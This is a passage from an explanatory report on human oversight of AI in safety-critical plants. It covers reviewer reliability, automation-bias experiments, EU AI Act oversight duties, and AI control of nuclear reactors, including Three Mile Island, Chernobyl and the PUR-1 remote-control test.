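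For each of these failures, the analyst chooses a base probability based on how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. The analyst then adjusts it for up to 17 other factors, such as poor displays, distraction or fatigue, each with its own weight. To do this, the analyst adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1, adds 1 to the total and multiplies the base probability by the result. For example, a base probability of 1 per cent with weights of 3 and 2 becomes 1% × (1 + 2 + 1), or 4 per cent.

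The analyst combines this probability of a mistake, Pc, with the probability of running out of time, Pt:

**Probability of failure = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)**

With a 4 per cent chance of a mistake, the crews from the earlier example would fail about 36 per cent of the time with 10 minutes and 7 per cent with 20. The extra ten minutes would raise d in the review condition from about 64 to 93 per cent, with the same people and equipment.

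Analysts cannot keep multiplying the failure rate down for each added check. The base figures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) come from people who already check their own work or have a colleague check it, so counting those checks again would make a crew look more reliable than it is. Later checks also happen under much the same conditions as the first, and the NRC says there are "no truly independent opportunities" to correct errors. In separate guidance on repeated human errors, the NRC therefore asks analysts to assess how much more likely one error makes the next.

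Bridges and colleagues, who are safety consultants, use a simpler method with larger multipliers. Extreme fatigue or a misleading control multiplies the error rate by 20, and barely adequate time multiplies it by 10. For an operator who practises a response once a year in otherwise perfect conditions, their formula gives a failure rate of about 2.2 per cent. Slight fatigue, which they consider normal in the process industry, doubles that rate. If the response requires coordination, the usual lack of rules for spoken communication then triples it, to about 13 per cent. Practising twice a year would reduce this to about 9 per cent.

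The difference matters because Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator whose estimated failure rate is above 10 per cent. They also never credit an operator with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10, however good the estimate. Similarly, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company claim that an alarm and an operator's response reduce risk by a factor of up to 10, but a company that claims more must meet the full requirements for a safety system. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave no credit for alarms, while others allowed a factor of 100.

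A factor of 10 corresponds to a catch rate of 90 per cent, the higher of the two figures in the first example. An analyst would therefore normally treat that reviewer as the best a human safeguard can be.

Drills provide more direct evidence than formulas. Bridges and colleagues report 98 tests at three companies, in which supervisors handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. All the operators passed, with average times of two to seven minutes against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If every response was equally reliable, 98 successes suggest a failure rate below about 3 per cent. But some responses had only five tests each, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The card also told operators there was a problem, so the drills did not test whether they would notice the alarm.

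An operator might catch many of an AI's unpredictable mistakes, but a safety analyst would have little basis for claiming so in advance. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for a response that requires an operator to diagnose a novel fault. An engineer can write instructions and run drills for a stuck valve, but Adelard doubts that anyone could list every way a complex AI system might fail.

### Matching oversight to consequences

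The usual proposal is to require more human involvement where mistakes would do more harm. Sharma and Pursiainen followed this principle in March 2026 when they proposed four oversight modes: human in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop and in command. They choose between the modes based on factors that include the complexity of the task, the consequences of errors, the time available and the operator's mental workload. They expect one system to use several modes at once or switch between them.

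Their examples concern AI that operates robots and vehicles. For machines that inspect power lines and pipelines, they recommend supervision or approval, with a human in command during large outages. In hospitals, approval is the default. In space, where communication delays make it hard to intervene, routine operation can be fully automatic or supervised.

Under the review condition, requiring approval for high-consequence actions is justified as long as reviewers catch a reasonable share of errors and a wrong refusal does little damage. But severe consequences do not make reviewers better at finding mistakes. An operator who accepts every request catches no errors, so approval provides no more protection than full automation, even though it looks much stricter. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to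 do it.

Severity and speed can also call for different modes. A cascading grid failure is severe enough to justify human approval but spreads too fast to wait for it, so Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there. They point out that the EU's AI Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation, though it requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems. Where relevant, that requirement includes built-in limits that the AI cannot override.

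Sharma and Pursiainen's recommendation for crises is harder to assess. An AI is more likely to go wrong in a situation unlike its training data, which strengthens the case for human control. But they acknowledge that stress and too much information also impair human judgement, so p may rise just as d falls. Setting limits before the crisis avoids part of this problem, because people can do it without time pressure. Sharma and Pursiainen also recommend simulator exercises, which could show how well operators perform before they face a real emergency.

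*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* applies a similar principle to who may use an AI system. It rates systems on capability, autonomy, consequences and use, and bases the strictness of the access rules on the highest rating. An AI that controls infrastructure would therefore face strict rules even if it had little autonomy. Identifying users and keeping records make it easier to investigate a failure or withdraw access, but do not stop an authorised system from issuing a bad command.

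A plant can also require approval only for larger commands. The tank's AI could set the valve anywhere up to 25 per cent open without approval, because an overflow would then take 20 minutes and the operator needs only seven to intervene. It would need approval to open the valve further, because at full flow the tank could overflow in five minutes. The operator would have time to consider the request, because with the valve at 25 per cent the tank takes ten minutes to run dry even when the plant is busiest.

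## How well people supervise automated systems

Extra time to consider an AI's request helps operators only if they still understand the process well enough to judge the request. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes this understanding. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators therefore still have to do the hardest parts of the job, but without the routine work that kept them in practice.

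### How skills fade

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, compared how experienced and inexperienced operators change the setting of a process by hand. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and the process swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a beginner. When such an operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, and it can be hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the operator's corrections.

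Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed controller has no such chance to prepare. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice affected the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not make the manual recovery required. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) uses the crash to illustrate how fragile skills can become when automation usually does the work, but warns against attributing it to automation bias alone.

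Good automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose the plant draws 3 cubic metres of water a minute from the tank in the earlier examples, and the inlet valve can supply up to 4. If the tank springs a leak of 1 cubic metre a minute, the controller opens the valve fully and the level stays at two metres. If the leak then grows to 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the valve can't open any further, and the tank runs dry in 40 minutes. An operator who watched only the water level would have seen no sign of the first leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements as well, such as a valve opening much further than normal.

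Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more factors than a person can. At best, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

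Many of the people who monitored the first automated plants had the advantage of having once run them by hand. Bainbridge doubted that later operators would have the same skills, and suggested that they take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems. Plants with the most reliable automation may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

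### The 2014 meta-analysis

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument and did not measure how much worse people perform as automation increases. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and three colleagues tried to measure this by combining 18 experiments. Three of the four, including Onnasch and Wickens, defended it with another researcher in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They summarise its main finding as a trade-off: more automation improves performance while the automation works, but worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

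The meta-analysis ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work a machine does instead of a person. It divided that work into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the tank, a program could display the water level, diagnose a leak, recommend closing a valve or close the valve itself. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

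Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
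| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the process is doing and where it is heading. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations also measure how consistently an outcome changed, not how much, because few of the original experiments reported effect sizes.

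People's performance after a breakdown seemed to drop sharply when the system went from analysing the situation to choosing an action. In six of the experiments, some participants had a system that only helped them understand the situation, while others had one that also chose or carried out an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people who have to choose an action keep track of the process in order to choose well, while people who receive a recommendation can stop tracking it.

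If this is right, a program that diagnoses the leak and leaves the operator to decide what to do would be safer in a breakdown than one that recommends closing a valve. But the evidence for a sharp boundary is weak. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured how people performed after a breakdown, and the researchers looked for the boundary only after seeing the main results.

Automation can lower expected harm by reducing f, the frequency of errors, but it can also raise expected harm by increasing q, the chance that nobody catches an error that does occur. The correlations cannot show which effect is larger.

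### Nuclear crews in a realistic simulator

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Norwegian institute IFE doubt that the trade-off applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military staff did a task outside their expertise. In another, which tested air traffic controllers, automation did not correlate with any of the measured outcomes.

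*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction with licensed operating crews in a simulator that reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. During each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to recognise the problem and close a second valve to stop the loss of pressure.

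More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the stuck valve. Their situation awareness improved with automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicted. But the operators reported more trouble staying involved in the process as automation increased.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes three other simulator studies. In a French experiment from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators, so the experiment is only limited evidence about professional crews.

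In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and relied on the operators when something failed. The researchers examined 17 occasions on which operators had probably lost track of the process, and concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. This suggests that crews can work with a highly automated plant, but the study did not compare them with crews who had less automation, so the automation may still have had drawbacks.

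For the remaining study, from 1998, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting how often, and for how long, automatic devices were active, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. A nuclear plant contains many separate controllers, interlocks and protective devices, so it may not have a single degree of automation that researchers can relate to human performance.

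Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test of the trade-off, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. Crews never had to deal with automation that stopped working or gave wrong instructions.
- The researchers measured situation awareness by asking which readings had been important, which is different from knowing what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
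- The researchers gave too little weight to the operators' own reports, which fitted the predicted trade-off.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal operation with losses after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. This partly addresses the concern about the number of crews, but not the objection that the procedure system never failed.

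That objection matters most for supervising AI. A correct procedure system may well help a crew find a stuck valve, but a crew supervising an AI also has to notice when the AI recommends closing the wrong valve. The experiment provides no evidence on how often crews would notice. Still, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that most evidence for the trade-off comes from students doing simplified tasks. The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for beginners but remains an open question for licensed crews whose automation makes a mistake. A safety analyst has no good basis for assuming that professional training removes the problem, or for estimating its size from the laboratory results.

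### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when an operator closes the wrong valve on an AI's recommendation. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, such as a leak for which the AI raised no alarm.

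Few experiments have tested AI advice in control rooms, where such tools are new. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes their use in the control rooms of electricity transmission companies as still at an early stage. One of the closest experiments is *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which simulated a formaldehyde plant. It divided 92 participants into four groups of 23, each with different support for handling alarms, and one group had an AI assistant. The setting was realistic, but the participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25, so the results are weak evidence about experienced operators.

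There is much more evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
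|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias about 7 per cent of the time and were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. Stein cites studies in which clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after receiving automated advice.

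These percentages do not all measure the same thing. A radiologist who rates a mammogram wrongly might have made a mistake without the AI too, but when a clinician abandons a correct answer, the AI has clearly made the result worse. The pathologists may also have been harder to mislead because they had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's suggestion.

Participants' motivation probably explains some of the variation too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something like their real job found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This supports Jamieson and Skraaning's caution about laboratory results, but the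 mammogram experiment shows that specialists doing a familiar task can also be badly misled.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. One group followed wrong AI advice in 143 cases (9.0 per cent) and the other in 20 cases (3.9 per cent), but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. At a plant, each such rejection could be a wrong override, which counts against human review under the review condition. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it does not show how often people miss a problem that an AI fails to flag.

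AI advice can improve average performance and still raise expected harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

Suppose the first two figures applied to operators of the tank, with an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 decisions, its advice would prevent about 1,330 mistakes and cause about 5. The advice would save about $1.3 million if each prevented mistake would have spoiled a $1,000 batch of product, but it would cost about $2.4 million if each mistake it caused led to a $500,000 overflow. The plant would lose more money even though its operators made far fewer mistakes. Accuracy in interpreting X-rays does not predict accuracy in a control room, but an AI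 that makes common mistakes rarer and severe ones slightly more frequent could have this effect in any industry.

### What helps people catch errors

Telling people that an AI can be wrong does not necessarily help them notice when it is. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one particular mix. Participants who were warned got 32 per cent of those cases wrong, while those who were not warned got 35 per cent wrong and those who worked without an AI got only 4 per cent wrong.

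The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested whether people had acquired the AI's bias. On the same mix, the error rate was 15 per cent for people who had been warned, 24 per cent for those who had not, and 6 per cent for people who had never had the AI's help. People can therefore learn an AI's mistakes as well as lose their own skills, which is another problem for plants that count on operators to take over.

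Experiencing failures seems to reduce automation bias more than warnings do. Stein reports that aviation training reduces the bias most when instructors deliberately make the automation fail, though it does not eliminate it. In one set of cockpit simulations, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert still did so when the alert appeared. Asking operators how they would respond to a faulty AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

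Stein also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Requiring people to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Adding a second person may not help, since teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Stein, who writes about AI that helps nuclear regulators review safety documents, fears that each reviewer may assume a colleague has checked the AI's work. These reviews are slow enough to leave people time to check, but months of correct output can lead them to think checking is unnecessary.

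A simpler improvement is to make wrong advice easy to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Operators in a control room might likewise catch a smaller share of errors if their program let them accept a command with one click but required a written reason to refuse it.

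Explanations do not always help people catch an AI's errors. Stein describes a large experiment with clinicians in which an accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI's answers came with explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Showing contradictory evidence on the same screen may not prevent mistakes either. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) reports that the participants worked with ten past patient cases. More accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When a prediction was wrong, their performance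 suffered even if the accompanying data did not support the prediction.

An explanation is more likely to help if people can check it against something other than the AI. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tested this with chest X-rays, giving participants wrong advice in 6 of 24 cases. Verifiable explanations encouraged participants to look at the relevant evidence, although looking at it does not guarantee that a person will find the mistake.

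Bainbridge recommended something similar for control rooms in 1983. Plants could use computer displays for detail but show the most important measurements on displays wired directly to the process, so that operators would still have them if the computer failed. Bainbridge also argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Many trained models do not meet this condition, because engineers often cannot trace how the models arrive at an answer.

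The case for regular practice at manual control is strong, but recent experiments with AI support it less directly. None of the experiments above tested whether an hour of manual control each week would help an operator catch an AI's mistakes. Practice probably helps most when an operator has to take over after a failure. Noticing a subtle error in a recommendation may depend more on having independent information and experience of how the AI goes wrong.

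### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues say its purpose is to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The Act's high-risk uses include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This does not cover all AI in infrastructure. For example, a program that only recommends when to service a turbine might not qualify, even though bad maintenance advice can make accidents more likely.

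Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether an infrastructure operator already has to comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organisations that use such AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

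Several of these requirements fit the evidence well. An operator who cannot interpret an AI's output or override it has little chance of preventing harm. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest protection on the list, since a warning in the cell experiment lowered the error rate only from 35 to 32 per cent while people were using the AI. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

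Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish detecting an AI's errors from taking over when it fails, and the two require different abilities. A stop button helps an operator take over, but only if the operator has noticed that something is wrong. After pressing it, the operator may still have to run the plant by hand.

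A plant could measure how often crews catch errors by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator exercises. Bainbridge warned against making a real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, but a simulator avoids that problem. To support the claim that crews catch at least 90 per cent of errors, they would need to catch about 30 wrong recommendations in a row. The rate at work could still be lower, because crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

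## AI in nuclear power plants

A nuclear power plant has crews who train regularly in simulators and automatic protection that acts without them. A wrong command from an AI would have to get past several barriers before it could hurt anyone. The severity of the outcome depends more on whether the AI can weaken those barriers than on whether it moves the reactor's control rods.

### From a wrong rod command to shutdown

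Suppose an AI regulates the power of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, and moves a group of control rods too far out of the core. Uranium atoms release heat and neutrons when they split, and the neutrons split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them speeds up this chain reaction and raises the power.

The reactor's power rises fairly slowly at first because the motors move the control rods by no more than a few centimetres a second, and because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons appear only seconds after the split that caused them, which delays the reaction's response. If the chain reaction grew strong enough to sustain itself without these late neutrons, the power could multiply within a fraction of a second.

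If an AI withdraws a reactor's control rods too far, power rises, but physical feedback resists the rise. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. Hotter water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium most easily. Engineers use reactivity to measure a chain reaction's tendency to grow or shrink. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that each step the rods move outwards adds 10 units of reactivity and each 1 per cent rise in power removes 15. If the AI withdraws the rods 6 steps too far at full power, the power settles at 104 per cent. If it withdraws them 18 steps too far, the power rises towards 112 per cent.

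The reactor protection system, the plant's equivalent of the safety switch on the tank, would intervene before then. It typically has four channels with separate sensors. When at least two of them measure power above the limit, often about 109 per cent of full power, the system cuts the electricity to the magnets that hold up the rods. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds and the chain reaction stops. Because the system needs two channels to agree, one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Other measurements, such as temperature and pressure, can also trigger it.

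The AI cannot stop the rods from falling if its commands reach only the rod motors. In the example, the protection system would act at the fourteenth step. A fixed limit of 13 extra steps would keep the power just below 109 per cent, so the plant would not have to shut down.

### Decay heat

The fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat after the reactor shuts down. This decay heat falls quickly at first, then more slowly. The table gives approximate figures for a core that has run for a long time at 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

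| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000 MW core | Boiling water it can turn to steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 6.5% | 195 MW | 310 tonnes an hour |
| One hour | 1.5% | 45 MW | 72 tonnes an hour |
| One day | 0.4% | 12 MW | 19 tonnes an hour |
| One week | 0.2% | 6 MW | 10 tonnes an hour |

After an hour, for example, the heat is 0.015 × 3,000, or 45 megawatts. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.26 megajoules, so the core can boil away about 20 kilograms a second. If nothing replaces that water or removes the heat in another way, the fuel eventually overheats and melts. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

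An AI that controls only the rods can therefore do much less damage than one that controls the cooling or the protection system.

| Stage | Authority that would change the outcome | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rods move too far | Larger or faster rod movements | The protection system has to act more often and has less time |
| Protection system detects the rise | Changing its limits or bypassing its channels | The power keeps rising and damages the fuel |
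| Pumps remove decay heat | Stopping emergency pumps or closing their valves | The core melts although the reactor has shut down |
| Containment building holds in radioactive material | Opening vents or isolation valves | Radioactive material reaches the public |

Each row below the first involves equipment that must work after something else has failed. An AI that controls both the control rods and the emergency pumps could cause a fault and disable the response to it. Keeping these powers in separate systems limits the damage a single wrong command can do, even if the AI regulates the rods all day without approval.

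Operators also have less time to intervene in a shutdown than in a cooling failure. Nobody could review a shutdown command in the seconds available, so the protection system has to act alone. Cooling failures usually take longer to damage the core, so a crew has time to correct them, though it may also misunderstand them.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began early on 28 March, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The control rods dropped within seconds and shut down the reactor as intended. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

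A light in the control room showed only whether a valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators mistakenly believed the valve was closed. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was also pushing water up into the tank where another instrument measured the level, so the system appeared to hold too much water. The operators sharply cut the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and about half of the core melted.

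The automatic system had made the right decision, and people overrode it. Under the review condition, this was a wrong override, and it did far more harm than leaving the system alone would have. The containment building kept the harm to the public small. On average, people nearby received less radiation than from a chest X-ray.

At Three Mile Island, transferring control of the rods from the operators to an AI would have changed nothing, because the rods were already in the core. An AI adviser might have helped or made things worse, depending on which readings it received. If it had relied on the same indicator light and water level reading as the operators, it would probably have agreed with them. The high temperature in the pipe behind the valve was a sign of escaping steam, but the operators were used to high readings there because the valve had leaked before the accident. An AI that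 compared that temperature with the falling pressure might have recognised that the valve was open. But an AI trained on the plant's recent records might equally have learned to treat the high temperature as normal.

### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the operators put the reactor into a state in which its safeguards could no longer protect it. On the night of 26 April 1986, they were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had switched off the emergency cooling system and blocked some of the signals that would have shut the reactor down automatically. After the power dropped far below the level planned for the test, they withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it.

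The reactor's design made this much more dangerous than it would have been in a pressurised water reactor. When water in the core turned to steam, the chain reaction sped up instead of slowing down. The control rods took nearly 20 seconds to enter the core fully, and their graphite sections at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. About 30 people died in the following months, and estimates of later cancer deaths are disputed but run into the thousands.

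In 1992, an advisory group to the IAEA put more weight on the reactor's design than on the safeguards that the operators switched off, which accounts of the Chernobyl accident often emphasise. The group concluded that the missing emergency cooling had not affected the outcome. The weakening of the shutdown system mattered most, and it was less visible because nobody had disconnected the system. With so few rods left in the core, the system had little immediate effect where it was needed.

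An AI could put a plant into a similar state without any authority over its safety system. Suppose it has to hold the power at a target while something in the core absorbs more and more neutrons. The AI keeps withdrawing control rods to compensate. Each command is small and the power looks steady, but the margin for a fast shutdown disappears. Limiting the size of each command would not prevent this, so the plant would need a separate limit on how many rods may be out at once, enforced by equipment that the AI cannot change.

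### The test on Purdue's reactor

In 2026, researchers let a learning system adjust the power of a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's July news release, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), describes the test on PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The laboratory worked with Purdue and the University of Illinois. Their system linked the reactor in real time to high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

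The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model, a program that learns from rewards which actions work best. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system calculated movements for one auxiliary control rod that smoothed out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at Purdue moved a rod by hand. According to Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's AI division, the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds that the test built on digital-twin technology, which uses a detailed computer model of a reactor. The laboratory had demonstrated that technology with Idaho State University in 2023.

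The model had high autonomy but very little authority. It controlled one auxiliary rod, made small corrections, and could not override the reactor's protection. The test shows that such a control loop can work on a physical reactor, even when the computers are more than a thousand miles away. The laboratory reports no trial in which the model gave a dangerous command or the connection failed, so the test provides little evidence of how often such a system goes wrong or how well the safeguards would catch it.

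PUR-1's small size also limits how far the result applies to large plants. The reactor produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat at full power, roughly 300,000 times less than a 3,000-megawatt core. Just after a shutdown, its decay heat is about 650 watts, less than a hair dryer uses. Three Mile Island and Fukushima went wrong after shutdown, when decay heat still had to be removed, but PUR-1 produces so little that removing it is barely a problem.

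### Learning controllers in simulators

Most other evidence on AI control of reactors comes from simulations. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to write control-rod movements as numbers. They ran each proposed movement in a physics simulator to check whether the reactor reached the requested power. They judged the model by that result rather than by how closely it matched a reference answer, because different rod movements can produce the same change in power.

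More training data made the model much more reliable. With 1,000 training scenarios, the model brought the reactor within 1 per cent of the target power in 6 per cent of tests. With 100,000 scenarios, it succeeded in 92 per cent, and final errors larger than 10 per cent disappeared. The same basic model, adapted to a second simulator, succeeded in more than 94 per cent of runs.

Each set of tests had 2,000 runs, so a success rate of 92 per cent leaves 160 runs outside the 1 per cent band. Many of those misses might be harmless. Larger errors matter more, but finding none in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 670. Bye's figure for the failure rate in nuclear process control is around one in a million, and supporting that would take about 3 million runs without a failure. A simulator could provide that many runs, but they would show only that the model works in the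 conditions the simulator reproduces.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They tested a single change of power in simulation, and did not test faulty sensors, abnormal conditions or the model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty. They present the model as one part of a plant with monitoring and several layers of protection, and say it is not a safety solution by itself. The model's training examples were balanced between four kinds of rod movement, but in 95 per cent of runs it moved a single group of rods, although nobody had specified that it should. The researchers regard this as a sign that it learned which strategy is most reliable. They may be right, but plant operators would also want to know what the model does when that group is stuck.

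El-Genk and Schriener (2026) of the University of New Mexico found in *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* that accurate predictions do not guarantee good control. Their first models learned from examples of correct rod positions and predicted them very accurately, but performed so poorly when connected to a simulated reactor in real time that the team dropped them. This is probably because a controller's small errors change the reactor's state, so it then has to act on readings unlike those it learned from.

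The team then trained reinforcement-learning models connected to the simulated reactor. During start-up, these models placed the rods within 1.6 per cent of the intended positions, and within 0.7 per cent once the models ran in the software version of an industrial controller. Student researchers at Purdue also started up the simulated reactor in New Mexico over an encrypted connection. The person at the terminal chose the power level, and the AI moved the rods.

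### Autonomous microreactors

The reactor simulated in New Mexico is a microreactor design, small enough to build in a factory and deliver by lorry. Microreactors could supply remote towns, mines or military bases, where a full crew for each reactor would be expensive. El-Genk and Schriener envisage one team supervising several reactors at distant sites from a control centre. Each reactor would have to run safely by itself if the connection failed or an attacker cut it.

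Their design produces 1 to 10 megawatts of heat, which liquid sodium carries away. Hot sodium rises and cool sodium sinks, so the sodium circulates through the core without a pump. If the normal heat exchanger fails, air flowing naturally around the outside of the vessel can remove the decay heat. For a 10-megawatt reactor, that heat is about 650 kilowatts just after shutdown. An hour later it is about 150 kilowatts, compared with 45 megawatts in the large core.

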